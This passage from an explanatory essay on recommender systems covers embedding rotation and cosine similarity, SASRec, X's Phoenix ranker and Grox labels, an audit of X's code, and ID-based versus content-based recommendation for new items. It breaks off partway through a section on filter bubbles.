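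The update rule changes an item's embedding only when the log contains a rating of that item, so an unseen item like E keeps its initial values, which are usually random.

### Rotating the factors

Even where a factor lines up with a genre, the individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning. Picture the users and items as points on a sheet of paper, with each embedding giving the coordinates of one point. If we rotate all the points around the origin by the same angle, every coordinate changes, but the lengths and angles stay the same, and so do the dot products. For a rotation matrix *R*,

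(*Rp*) · (*Rq*) = *p*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*Rq* = *p* · *q*,

because *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity matrix. The regularization penalty stays the same too, since it depends only on lengths. The loss therefore can't favour one rotation over another.

Rotating every embedding by the same angle changes what each number represents but not the scores. Earlier, user 3 had the embedding (0.9, 0.1), the pasta video had (0.8, 0.2) and the chess lesson had (0.1, 0.9), so the first number could be read as "food" and the second as "chess". Rotating all three by 45 degrees gives (0.57, 0.71), (0.42, 0.71) and (−0.57, 0.71). The first number is now positive for the pasta video and negative for the chess lesson, and the second is the same for all three. User 3 still scores 0.74 with the pasta video and 0.18 with the chess lesson.

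Koren and colleagues could label their axes because they plotted the most important dimensions of a matrix decomposition, which picks one rotation by putting the direction that explains the most variation first. This convention is useful, but the predictions don't depend on which rotation is chosen. That may help explain why people who work on recommenders seem uninterested in interpreting the factors, unlike many others who use factor models, as the online notes *Recommender Systems and Collaborative Filtering* (2019) remark.

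The problem matters in practice at Netflix, where other programs use the recommender's embeddings as inputs. In *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025) compared embeddings of the same items from models trained on data from two weeks apart. The average cosine was 0.04, so by this measure the two embeddings of an item were almost unrelated. They then transformed the newer embeddings to match the older ones as closely as possible without changing any dot product between users and items, and the average cosine rose to 0.82. Most of the difference had come from the choice of coordinates rather than changes in what the models had learned. Their recommender was a transformer, a kind of sequence model, but the same ambiguity affects any model that scores items by a dot product.

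### When cosine similarity becomes arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that the cosine between two items' embeddings can be an unreliable measure of their similarity, depending on the training objective. Rotation preserves the angles between items, but some objectives also allow *stretching*. For example, training can multiply one coordinate of every item by 10 and divide the same coordinate of every user by 10. This changes the angles between items without changing the dot products between users and items.

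| | Original | Rotated by 45 degrees | Second coordinate stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 3 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.57, 0.71) | (0.9, 0.01) |
| B: pasta video | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.42, 0.71) | (0.8, 2) |
| C: chess lesson | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.57, 0.71) | (0.1, 9) |
| Score of user 3 with B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Score of user 3 with C | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Cosine between B and C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
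| Sum of all squared coordinates | 2.32 | 2.32 | 86.46 |

All three versions make the same recommendations to user 3. In the first two, the pasta video and the chess lesson are rather different, while in the third they are nearly identical.

Steck and colleagues analysed a linear model in which each item has two embeddings. One contributes to the embeddings of the users who consumed the item, and the other produces its scores. They compared two ways of regularizing this model:

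- One objective penalizes the *product* of the two tables of embeddings. Stretching leaves the product unchanged, so the cosine similarities are arbitrary. In an extreme case, with as many factors as items, one valid solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0, so that each item is similar only to itself.
- The other objective penalizes the user embeddings and the item embeddings *separately*. Stretching changes this penalty, as the last row of the table illustrates, so training settles on one scale for each coordinate. The solution is unique except for rotation, and so the cosines are unique.

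Koren and colleagues' loss also penalizes the two sets of embeddings separately. Earlier experiments had found that this kind of objective can predict held-out data less well than one that penalizes their product. The separate penalty makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the scale it selects gives the best measure of similarity in meaning.

Steck and colleagues illustrated the problem with simulated data, because they knew of no good measure of similarity in meaning for real items. They generated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and trained models with 50 factors. Three reasonable scalings of one solution to the product objective gave very different patterns of similarity between items, and the separate objective gave yet another. They proved their results only for linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, since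 different layers often have different kinds of regularization, but did not test this.

One remedy is to compare items by their predicted scores across all users instead of by their embeddings, since stretching doesn't affect the predictions. Another is to train the model on cosines from the start. Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective rather than the cosine. If training requires every item embedding to have length 1, stretching will generally break that rule. The proof omits the case where stretching one coordinate offsets shrinking another, but the two can't cancel for every item at once in a large and varied catalogue. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 *after* training doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed their directions.

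## Sequence models built on item IDs, and what X's published code shows

In its basic form, matrix factorization gives a viewer the same embedding whatever order they watched things in. But order can matter, since someone who watched ten chess lessons last year and three bread-baking videos this morning probably wants more baking. Many recommenders therefore treat a history as a sequence and predict the next item, much as a language model predicts the next word. The sequence can still consist only of item IDs.

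### Predicting the next item

The usual reference point for this design is SASRec, which Kang and McAuley introduced in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (2018). SASRec is a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It looks up an embedding for each item in the user's history and adds a second list of numbers that encodes the item's place in the sequence. It then mixes the embeddings by *self-attention*. The output at each position is a weighted average over the items up to that point, and the weight of item *j* at position *t* is

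*a*ₜⱼ = exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₗ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ₗ / √*d*).

Here *q*ₜ (the *query*) and *k*ⱼ (the *key*) are the embeddings at positions *t* and *j*, multiplied by one learned matrix for queries and another for keys. *d* is the length of the embeddings, and the sum runs over the positions up to *t*. An item gets more weight the better its key matches the query. After some further processing, the model takes the dot product of the last output with the embedding of every item in the catalogue and recommends the items that score highest.

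Suppose a viewer has watched the chess lesson C, with the embedding (0.1, 0.9), and then the bread video A, with the embedding (0.9, 0.1). If we leave out the learned matrices, the position numbers and the division by √*d*, the most recent video gets a weight of 0.65 and the earlier one 0.35. The output is (0.62, 0.38), which gives the pasta video B, whose embedding is (0.8, 0.2), a score of 0.57. If the viewer had watched the two videos in the opposite order, B would score 0.43.

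SASRec's training labels come from the user's history. At each position, the model learns to score the item the user consumed next above a random item the user never consumed, so a history of 50 items provides 49 examples.

### A language model's design without its knowledge

A language model can complete a sentence about sourdough because its training text contained many sentences about sourdough. The same kind of network trained from scratch on sequences of item IDs learns which IDs tend to follow which. The word "sourdough" never appears in its input, even if half of the items are about it. Consistently replacing every item's ID with a new one would not affect what SASRec, one such network, learns about the items, and the same is true of matrix factorization.

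This distinction is easy to miss with X, which describes Phoenix, the model that ranks its For You feed, as a "Grok-based transformer". Grok is the language model of the AI company xAI. *Phoenix* (2026), the documentation that came with X's code in January, says that engineers ported the transformer from the public release of Grok-1 and gave it new input embeddings. It doesn't mention reusing what Grok-1 had learned from text.

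The small trained version of Phoenix that X published in May 2026 has two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, so it doesn't contain Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters. The download is about 3 gigabytes, but a standard transformer with those dimensions has only a couple of million weights, which take up a few megabytes. Nearly all of the download must therefore be something else, most likely tables of embeddings. Those tables contain most of what such a model has learned about particular users, authors and posts.

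### Two-tower retrieval

For retrieval, X uses a *two-tower* model, a common design on large platforms. One network (the user tower) computes an embedding for the user, and another (the candidate tower) computes one for each post. The towers share no information until the system takes the dot product of their outputs. Since a post's embedding doesn't depend on the user, the system can compute it in advance. When someone opens the app, the system only has to compute the user's embedding and search for the posts closest to it.

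In Phoenix, the user tower is a transformer with the same architecture as the ranker. Both towers scale their embeddings to length 1, so their dot product equals their cosine similarity. The search is approximate, meaning it skips most of the millions of posts and misses a few good ones.

A drawback of keeping the towers apart is that a single embedding has to represent all of a person's interests. Say the first coordinate stands for baking and the second for chess. Someone who likes both equally gets (0.71, 0.71), which scores 0.71 with a pure baking or pure chess post, but 1.0 with a post about chess-themed cakes. A ranker can avoid this problem by weighing the person's history separately for each candidate, so that the baking part counts when it scores a baking post.

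Nothing about two towers determines whether a system uses content. Engineers can feed the candidate tower a post's text, its ID or both.

### From a request to a list of candidates

When someone opens the For You feed, a program called Home Mixer fetches their recent actions and the list of accounts they follow. It collects candidate posts by followed accounts from Thunder, a store of recent posts, and candidates by other accounts from Phoenix's two-tower model. Home Mixer then fetches each post's details, such as its text, media and author, and removes duplicates, posts by blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.

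At this point, one filter drops posts that contain a keyword the user has muted. It uses plain text matching, so muting "apple" would remove posts about apple pie as well as posts about Apple's phones.

### The hashed lookup

Phoenix needs embeddings for the user, the posts and their authors. Matrix factorization would keep one row of numbers for each ID, which is impractical when users publish new posts every second, so Phoenix uses *hashing*. A hash function turns an ID of any size into a row number in a table of fixed size. The same ID always gets the same row, but similar IDs usually end up in unrelated rows.

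When 100 million posts share a table of a million rows, each row serves about 100 posts, and a model with one hash function couldn't tell those posts apart. Both of Phoenix's models therefore use several hash functions. Each function points to a row, and the model combines the rows, most simply by adding them. With two independent hash functions and a million rows for each, the chance that a given post shares both rows with any of the others is about 1 in 10,000.

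Hashing saves memory but adds no information about content. Two posts with identical text have different IDs and so get unrelated embeddings. A post about football may share a row with a post about bread, and training on one then slightly alters the embedding of the other. A new post has an embedding immediately, but its values come from earlier, unrelated posts that used the same rows.

The author's ID helps with new posts. If the new bread-baking video E, which nobody has watched, came from the same account as the bread video A, Phoenix could connect the two through the author's embedding. People who post about baking often do so again, so the author's ID can partly stand in for content. It doesn't help with the first post from a new account, or when a baker starts posting about politics.

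### Predicted actions and the weighted sum

The ranker receives a sequence of past interactions followed by the candidate posts. Each past interaction combines the post, its author, what the user did and where in the app they did it. Since the action is part of the input, Phoenix can treat a post that someone liked differently from one that made them block the author. A candidate has the same parts except for the action, which the ranker has to predict.

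In the ranker, each candidate post attends to the user and the history but not to the other candidates, so a post's predictions don't depend on which other posts are being ranked. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August 2026 code, points out that this makes scores safe to reuse. X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so refreshing the feed within that time may not run the model again.

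X's list of predictions grew from 15 actions in May to about sixty predictions by August, including how many seconds the user would spend on a post. In August X also published the weights used to sum these predictions into a score, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists many of them. The table applies five of these weights to two posts with invented probabilities.

| Action | Weight in August 2026 | Probability for post 1 | Probability for post 2 |
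|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 5% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Weighted sum | | 0.074 | 0.149 |

Post 2 scores twice as high although the user is only half as likely to like it. A report has a huge weight because reports are rare. Some readers of the code thought the numbers meant that one report cancels 468 likes, so X added a note explaining that the weights apply to probabilities for a particular viewer, not to counts of other people's actions.

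These weights change often. Mick's early December thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports −55.72 for "not interested" and 0.708 for a like. The "not interested" penalty has grown since August, but it has fallen from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times.

X also adjusts the total. For example, it reduces the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 25%. Another adjustment lets X try out new posts. In the August code, a post with fewer than 1,000 views from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers could move up to about the 15th or 16th place in a feed. Viewers' responses then provide the behavioural data that the ranker lacked. By December, according to Mick, X was trying out new posts only on people who could read the posts' language, which is a crude use of content.

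All of these predictions concern what the user will do. The same would be true of the models that Elon Musk, X's owner, announced in October. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that they are meant to predict viewing time better and to identify posts that people read to the end.

### Grox, the service that processes the posts

X analyses the content of posts with a separate service called Grox, which was new in the May 2026 release. Grox processes text, images and speech. It labels posts as spam or as violations of X's rules, assigns them to categories, and computes embeddings from their content.

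The clearest use of such labels is filtering. After ranking, X checks the selected posts and removes those that its systems have marked as spam, violent or gory. According to Antipov, the August code applies stricter rules to posts from strangers, so some kinds of spam and sexual content stay visible to an author's followers but disappear from other people's recommendations. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that X skips if the viewer follows the author. X also uses the labels to try to avoid placing adverts next to unsuitable posts. The May release added a topic-based source of candidates, which presumably needs the category labels, although X's overview doesn't describe the connection.

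A filter can keep a post out of the feed, but it doesn't help the ranker match a bread recipe with someone who bakes. The ranker could do that only if the post's content influenced the predictions or the score.

By December it may have started to influence the score. Mick reports that X's spam check, which uses Grok, now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks, and that X looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates while it builds a feed. According to X, predicted replies no longer count when it ranks a post with the label for replies. With this label, post 2 in the table above would lose 0.15 points and end up just below zero. Mick thinks this is probably already happening but couldn't confirm it, because the public code doesn't include the last switch in the chain.

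### Whether content reaches the ranker

In the May 2026 code, the ranker appears to receive no direct information about a post's content. The documentation from January and May lists its inputs as users, posts, authors, actions and places in the app, with the first three as hashed IDs. It lists no text, images or labels from Grox.

The embeddings may still contain information about subjects. Film embeddings learned from ratings alone correspond to genres, and the same process could group posts about baking if the same people like them. But a film can collect ratings for decades, while X drops many posts after 48 hours. Most posts probably get too few interactions in that time for the model to learn much about them individually, so it may rely heavily on the author embeddings.

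The later releases make this reading of the May code less certain. According to Antipov, X's earlier releases contained mainly a demonstration version of Phoenix, while the 13 August release included the code that X uses to train and run it. Antipov and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* both describe the August ranker as predicting reactions from a user's behaviour. Neither mentions the text of posts as an input, but both descriptions are summaries that don't list every input.

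A component missing from a partial release may still be in use. In May, *X just open sourced its algorithm* contrasted the older system and its many components, including SimClusters, with the new code, which it described as a single transformer with "a handful of pipes around it". The August release then included SimClusters, which finds posts through communities of accounts with overlapping followers. Content features could also appear in a later release.

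The claim that Phoenix predicts reactions without processing the content of posts fits the January and May documentation, and nothing reported about the August release contradicts it. The broader claim that content has no effect on the order of the feed was reasonable in May but has been doubtful since December.

Both claims concern published code, which may differ from what X runs. In July, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release included the scoring weights, but *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists Phoenix's live trained parameters and the prompts for Grox among the things X held back. Outsiders can see how the ranker works, but without those parameters they can't reproduce its predictions for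 a real user.

### An audit of X's older code

In November, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) of the University of St. Gallen published a systematic audit of X's code. They examined the September 2025 version of the repository that Twitter first released in 2023. Their findings do not cover the rewritten system, with Phoenix and Grox, whose code X began publishing in January 2026.

The older repository has about 615,000 lines of code. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished feed, tracing each decision to the programs and data behind it. They also checked that the feed used each component, because X had left old code in place. They found 36 references to missing settings that looked like gaps but belonged to code that no longer ran. They then sorted the components into four levels by how well each could be inspected.

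| Level | What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The formula that scales an account's reputation score |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings X uses | The reduction for posts from strangers |
| III. Interface only | That the code calls a model, and what it returns | Grok's labels for posts |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

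In 13 places, the running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that the release didn't contain. The missing parts included the ranking models, the prompts behind Grok's labels and the values of the 30 ranking weights, which the public code set to zero. Outsiders could see which reactions X predicted, but not how each one affected a post's ranking. X's August 2026 release includes the weights for the new system.

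The audit also found that content could reach the older ranker through the Grok layer, which was off by default. When switched on, the layer attached 13 annotations to each post, including its category, whether it was spam and how much it resembled "slop". These annotations fed four filters, a later adjustment to the score and the ranking model itself. The release doesn't show whether X had turned the layer on or how much weight the ranking model gave the annotations. The inputs listed in the 2026 documentation include no such descriptions of a post's content.

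One annotation recorded a post's political inclination. According to a comment in the code, X used it only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, adjustment or model input in the release that used the annotation. A platform can thus compute a description of a post without using it to choose recommendations.

Bekavac and Mayer suggest testing whether paid verification badges affect ranking by comparing the scores of matched posts with the badge switched on and off. The same test would work for Grok's annotations. If removing them left the predictions unchanged, the ranker wasn't using them, even though they were among its inputs. Only someone with access to the trained model can run these tests.

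## When behaviour predicts better than description, and when it does not

Phoenix, X's ranking model, orders posts without any documented information about their content. A recommender that ignores content loses little accuracy on an item that thousands of people have already watched or bought, but a great deal on an item that nobody has tried. Since the Netflix Prize, researchers have tried to find how many people must have watched or bought an item before their behaviour predicts better than its description.

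### Ten ratings against a film's metadata

Pilászy and Tikk (2009), in *Recommending new movies*, collected *metadata* for the Netflix Prize films, meaning recorded facts about a film such as its genre or cast, and tested how well it predicts ratings. They first factorized the ratings, which gave each film *i* an embedding *q*ᵢ. They then looked for a single table of weights, *W*, that turns every film's metadata into something as close as possible to its embedding:

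*q*ᵢ ≈ *Wx*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is a long list, mostly zeros, with one entry for each possible feature. For a new film, the system computes *Wx* from the metadata alone and takes the dot product with each user's embedding.

Suppose someone tags the bread-baking video A with "food" and "baking", the pasta video B with "food" and the chess lesson C with "chess". The factor learned from the example log was 0.66 for A, 0.37 for B and −0.66 for C. The tag weights that reproduce these values are 0.37 for "food", 0.29 for "baking" and −0.66 for "chess". The new bread-baking video E has the tags "food" and "baking", so its factor is 0.37 + 0.29 = 0.66, the same as A's. The log alone had placed E halfway between baking and chess.

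With this method, Pilászy and Tikk came close to the accuracy of collaborative filtering, perhaps partly because of the number of features. Their programs could handle at least 60,000, several times the number of films. With that many features, a film's metadata nearly identifies it, so the weights can reproduce the embedding learned from the film's own ratings.

New films are a harder test because they have no such embedding to reproduce. Pilászy and Tikk compared the metadata with a simple predictor based on a few ratings of the new film, and concluded that even ten ratings were more useful than all the metadata.

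A rough calculation shows why ten ratings can be enough. On the Netflix data, predicting that everyone would give a film its average rating produced a typical error of about 1.05 stars. The average of ten randomly chosen ratings would typically miss the film's true average by about 1.05/√10 = 0.33 stars, and using it would raise the prediction error only to about 1.10. A real film's first ten raters may be fans, which would make the estimate worse. Netflix's personalized system had an error of 0.95, so personalizing the predictions reduced the error by only about a tenth compared with using the film's average.

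Koren reached a similar view of metadata while competing for the prize, writing in the blog post *Three levels of addressing the Netflix Prize* that modelling the actors or keywords of films was "not a prudent choice" for these data. Taking account of which films people had chosen to rate, whatever score they gave, greatly improved accuracy. But the films in the contest had about 5,600 ratings each on average, so metadata could add very little to them.

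### What ratings contain and metadata lacks

Every video tagged "food" and "baking" gets 0.66 in the example, including one with inaudible sound. Metadata usually describes what an item is about but not whether it is any good. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) provides some evidence that this matters. It predicted the film ratings of 25,000 users from different kinds of metadata, without using other people's ratings. Most kinds predicted poorly. The exception was keywords, which came mainly from users of the film site IMDb and were often phrases like "Cult" or "Good movie", so the metadata that worked best already contained people's opinions.

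A rating also sums up a person's reaction to everything about a film, including the acting, the pacing and the ending, without anyone having to work out which of these mattered. *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that the price and sales volume of a piece of clothing also influence whether people click on it. Unlike a model that receives only a photo of the garment, a model that uses IDs can learn both effects from the log.

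The advantage of behavioural data depends on the type of interaction. Someone who rates a film has usually seen it, but someone who clicks on a news story has seen only the headline and perhaps a picture. A program that processes the headline therefore has most of the information the reader acted on, so content should predict clicks better than it predicts ratings.

Collaborative filtering also works for any kind of item without needing a description, but this matters less than it did in 2009 because general-purpose models can now process most text and images. Yuan and colleagues note that a model trained on one platform's IDs is generally useless on another, because the IDs don't match.

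### New items and new users

*Keeping the Index Open* (2026) measured how badly a collaborative filter does on items with no behaviour to learn from. The experiment deleted every interaction with 742 of a catalogue's 3,706 items from the training data, and the filter then ranked those items for each user. On average, its top 20 contained 3.1% of the ones the user had consumed. Choosing 20 of the 742 at random would find 2.7%, and the difference was within the margin of error.

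A very simple content-based method scored 5.8%, which is still low but almost twice the collaborative filter's score. It compared the text of each new item with the text of the last item in the user's history, using a language model that had not been trained to make recommendations.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often people want new items. *Personalizing Incremental Video Search with Hybrid Text and ID Embeddings* (2026) describes a video search system with two models trained on the same pairs of videos that people had played, one using only IDs and the other only text. The ID model's coverage of sessions and users fell short by 12–13%, mostly because of videos missing from its training data. The system uses the text model to fill this gap.

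New users are less of a problem than new items. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the ID-based sequence model SASRec on both in *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders*. The table shows how often SASRec's ten recommendations included the item that a person consumed next.

| | Known users, known items | New users | New items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys on Amazon | 6.7% | 4.2% | 0.12% |
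| Short videos (MicroLens) | 8.4% | 5.1% | 0.07% |
| Games on Steam | 7.6% | 5.3% | 0.15% |

SASRec lost 30–40% of its accuracy with new users and at least 98% with new items. It represents people only by the items in their history, so for each new user in this test it could use between 1 and 10 items whose embeddings were already trained. A new item's embedding is still the random numbers it started with. *Cold-start recommendations in Collective Matrix Factorization* (2018) found the same imbalance with a different kind of model, which factorizes the ratings together with tables of user and item attributes.

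Other collaborative filters need more from a new user. GroupLens, the research group behind the film site MovieLens, used to ask people for 15 ratings before recommending anything. To find out whether this was necessary, the group hid all but a few of some users' ratings and tried to predict the hidden ones. It compared three algorithms with two baselines. One baseline predicted each film's average rating, and the other adjusted that average for how generously the user rated films.

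On most measures, even the best algorithm needed two or three ratings from a user to beat the plain average and at least four to beat the adjusted one. The item-to-item method needed at least 13 ratings to predict more accurately than the plain average, and with 19 it was still less accurate than the adjusted average. The user-to-user method predicted ratings well, but it recommended films so obscure that GroupLens couldn't check whether people would have liked them. Matrix factorization did well at both prediction and recommendation, though its recommendations were the least personalized of the three.

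These results seem to conflict with Amazon's statement that two or three purchases were enough for good recommendations, but the tasks were different. Amazon only had to find products related to a purchase, while GroupLens required predictions to be more accurate than a film's average rating.

A site that knows nothing about a visitor can still recommend what other people liked on average. That average summarises behaviour, so the site doesn't need descriptions of the items. This doesn't work for an item that nobody has tried, because there is no behaviour to average.

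### Replacing item IDs with headlines and pictures

Yuan and colleagues tested whether content could replace IDs altogether, including for popular items. They ran two versions of SASRec that differed only in where the item embeddings came from. One version looked them up by ID, and the other computed them from the item's text or picture with a *content encoder*, a neural network already trained on large collections of text or images. They then trained the encoder further along with the rest of the recommender.

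They used three datasets:

- clicks by 630,000 users of Microsoft's news service on 80,000 articles, which the encoder received as headlines
- purchases by 500,000 customers of the clothing company H&M from a range of 87,000 products, which it received as photos
- comments by 400,000 users of the Chinese video site Bilibili on 128,000 videos, which it received as cover images

The table shows how often the next item was among the top ten recommendations. The row for all items uses the best encoder, while the other two rows use a slightly weaker one for the news.

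| | News: IDs | News: headlines | Clothing: IDs | Clothing: photos | Videos: IDs | Videos: cover images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 17.71% | 18.68% | 6.84% | 7.24% | 3.03% | 3.28% |
| Items with fewer than 10 training interactions | 0.004% | 3.06% | 0.37% | 1.10% | 0.36% | 0.64% |
| Items absent from training | 0.01% | 0.59% | 0.01% | 0.68% | 0.01% | 0.08% |

Content models did far better than ID models on rare and new items, as expected. They also did 5–8% better across all items, which was surprising because ID models had dominated there for over a decade. The comparison may understate the advantage of content, because Yuan and colleagues searched thoroughly for the best settings for the ID models but could run only a limited search for the encoders.

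Content-based models outperformed ID models only after the encoder had been trained on the interaction log. When Yuan and colleagues used a good general-purpose encoder without further training, accuracy fell to 13.93% for news, 3.45% for clothing and 0.79% for videos, well below the ID models. Adding trainable layers on top of the fixed encoder closed part of the gap. The features useful for labelling photos or interpreting sentences evidently differ somewhat from those that predict what people will click on.

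Both models in this comparison learn from behaviour, but an ID model learns about each item separately. A trained encoder can apply what it learned from one headline to a similar one, so it can handle an article that nobody has read.

Training an image encoder together with the recommender took far more computation than training the ID model. On the clothing data, the ID model needed 4.3 minutes for one pass through the training set on a single graphics card. The model with the largest image encoder needed 102 minutes on eight more modern cards, or about 190 times as much card time. One full training run took nearly a week and cost about $2,000, and the whole study cost more than $140,000. The finished model was no slower at making recommendations than the ID model, but a large platform has far more data and has to retrain its models regularly. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues knew of no real-world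 recommender that trained its encoder and recommender together.

### How offline tests favour IDs

Researchers usually compare recommenders *offline*, by testing how well each one predicts interactions removed from an old log. These tests tend to contain few new items, so they hide the main weakness of IDs, which is handling new items.

One cause is a routine cleaning step called *5-core filtering*, which removes users and items with fewer than five interactions. Zhang and colleagues used it even though they were studying cold start. After the filter, an item could count as new only if at least five people had interacted with it and none of those interactions were in the training data. The training data included everything except the last two items in each person's history, so few items qualified. The Amazon toys dataset had 48 new items, compared with 11,876 known ones. The other two datasets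 had 730 and 635 new items, so their results are more reliable.

Measuring accuracy per interaction has a similar effect, because popular items account for most interactions. Yuan and colleagues found tens of thousands of items with fewer than ten interactions in their training data, including 32,000 news articles. So few of these appeared in the test set that the team had to collect another month of data to test them.

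The usual way of splitting the log can also give a model training data about items that should be new to it. Researchers hide each person's last interaction, whatever its date, and train on the earlier ones. Suppose one person's history ends in March and another's in June. When the model predicts the March choice, it may already have trained on choices from April and May. An article that was new in March could therefore have thousands of readers in the training data. On a live platform in March, an ID model would have had to rank that article with an untrained embedding.

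### Where the crossover lies

Yuan and colleagues repeated their experiment without the rarely seen items to compare IDs with content on well-known ones. Each row of the next table covers only items with at least the stated number of interactions.

| Minimum interactions | News: IDs | News: headlines | Clothing: IDs | Clothing: photos | Videos: IDs | Videos: cover images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
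| 20 | 20.12% | 20.19% | 7.89% | 8.05% | 3.48% | 3.57% |
| 50 | 20.65% | 20.89% | 8.88% | 8.83% | 4.04% | 4.02% |
| 200 | 22.00% | 21.73% | 11.15% | 11.10% | 10.04% | 9.98% |

IDs began to predict better than content when the minimum number of interactions per item was between 20 and 50 for clothing and videos, and between 50 and 200 for news. The typical item had more interactions than these minimums. The differences between IDs and content were tiny, at most about 3%.

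This suggests that, roughly, content predicts better for items with at most a handful of interactions, the two are about equal for items with tens or hundreds, and behaviour has a small advantage beyond that. In 2009, ten ratings were enough to predict better than a film's metadata. Ratings and clicks aren't directly comparable, but better encoders should raise the crossover point, because an item then needs more interactions before its ID embedding is more useful than its content.

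Newer comparisons support this. In *Understanding ID-Text Complementarity in Sequential Recommendation*, Collins, Kumar and colleagues (2025) at Snap compared text-based and ID-based recommenders on three groups of Amazon products and on Steam games. They did not train the text encoder on the log, only the layers that adapted its output for the recommender. This approach had clearly lost to IDs in 2023, but now the text-based recommender ranked the next item in the top ten more often on all four datasets, for example 9.4% of the time against 8.2% for beauty products. Their data had also gone through 5-core filtering, so brand-new items don't explain the result.

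The measure of success also affects the result. Collins and colleagues also used a score that rewards placing the right item near the top of the list. On this measure, IDs were still better for beauty products and toys, while text was better for sports equipment and, only slightly, for games. They suggest that text is good at finding roughly the right group of items, while IDs capture more precise patterns of behaviour within the group.

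The two models also often succeeded with different people. Among the beauty customers for whom at least one model had the right product in its top ten, both did for only 47%. This helps explain why adding their scores worked better than using either model alone.

Good text embeddings help little if the rest of the recommender can't make use of them. *What Matters in LLM-Based Feature Extractor for Recommender?* (2025) compared ways of adapting a language model's embeddings for recommendation. Adding IDs improved the results with a simple linear adapter, but text alone did best with a more powerful adapter that combined several small networks. A newer text encoder can also reduce accuracy. When *Keeping the Index Open* switched to an encoder that scored higher on general language benchmarks and changed nothing else, accuracy on new items fell by 19%.

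How a recommender represents users matters at least as much. Yuan and colleagues also tested a two-tower model that gave each user an ID instead of processing their history as a sequence. In this model, item IDs beat content on all three datasets. For clothing, IDs scored 4.93% and content scored 1.87%.

*Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?* (2026) reports that language models recommend poorly from text alone and improve greatly when they also receive embeddings learned from behaviour. But the text-only models in that comparison identified items by index numbers, which contain no information about content. The result therefore shows that behavioural data helps a language model, but not that it works better than a description.

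For a whole platform, the choice also depends on how much of what people consume is new. Zhang and colleagues tested a language model that recommends by generating the title of the next item. It was much better than SASRec for new items and much worse for known ones, possibly because unrelated items often have words in common in their titles. The share of new items at which the two would be equally accurate overall follows from their results:

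| | SASRec: known items | Titles: known items | SASRec: new items | Titles: new items | Share of new items needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 6.75% | 4.16% | 0.12% | 3.12% | 46% |
| Short videos | 8.41% | 4.67% | 0.07% | 1.21% | 77% |
| Games | 7.69% | 4.76% | 0.15% | 2.14% | 60% |

If a platform had to choose one of these two models, the one that uses titles would be better only if about half or more of what people consumed was missing from the training data. A shop with a stable range of products is unlikely to get near that level. A news site could exceed it within a day or two of training its model, because much of what people read each day is new. Retraining more often would lower the share of unseen items and make the ID model more competitive, but that model still couldn't recommend a story to its first readers.

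## Feedback loops, popularity and echo chambers

If a recommender rarely shows a news story, few people read it, and the log contains little data about it when engineers next retrain the model. This is one effect of a *feedback loop*, in which recommendations influence what people consume, and the log of what they consume is used to train the model that makes the next recommendations. People have blamed this loop for making hits even bigger, giving everyone the same taste, trapping individuals in narrow interests and polarizing politics. These outcomes differ, and a change that reduces one can make another worse.

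### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

*Popularity bias* is a recommender's tendency to recommend popular items more than users' own tastes would warrant. It affects which items people see, but it doesn't have to change anyone's range of subjects. If all the bakers end up watching the same bread video and all the chess players the same chess lesson, those two videos gain viewers at the expense of their rivals, but each group still watches videos on its own subject.

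*Homogenization* means that users become more alike. A *filter bubble* is a narrowed range of items for one person. An *echo chamber* is a setting in which people mostly encounter views they already share, which reinforces those views. Someone who watches only chess lessons has a narrow range but isn't in an echo chamber, while someone who reads about economics, health and crime may be in one if the articles on all three subjects share their political outlook.

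The internet activist Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" in 2011. Bruns (2019) writes in *Filter bubble* that people still see search engines, social media and their algorithms as a central cause of political polarization. Researchers have defined the term in several ways, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions about filter bubbles and both be right.

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) separates two measurements that earlier work had combined. It gives each item a position on a numerical genre scale. *Inter-user diversity* is the variance of users' average positions, and is high when different people consume different things. *Intra-user diversity* is the variance within one person's history, averaged over all users, and is high when individuals consume a wide range. The table shows both measures for two invented viewers who each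 watch two videos, on a scale from 0 (baking) to 10 (chess).

| | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
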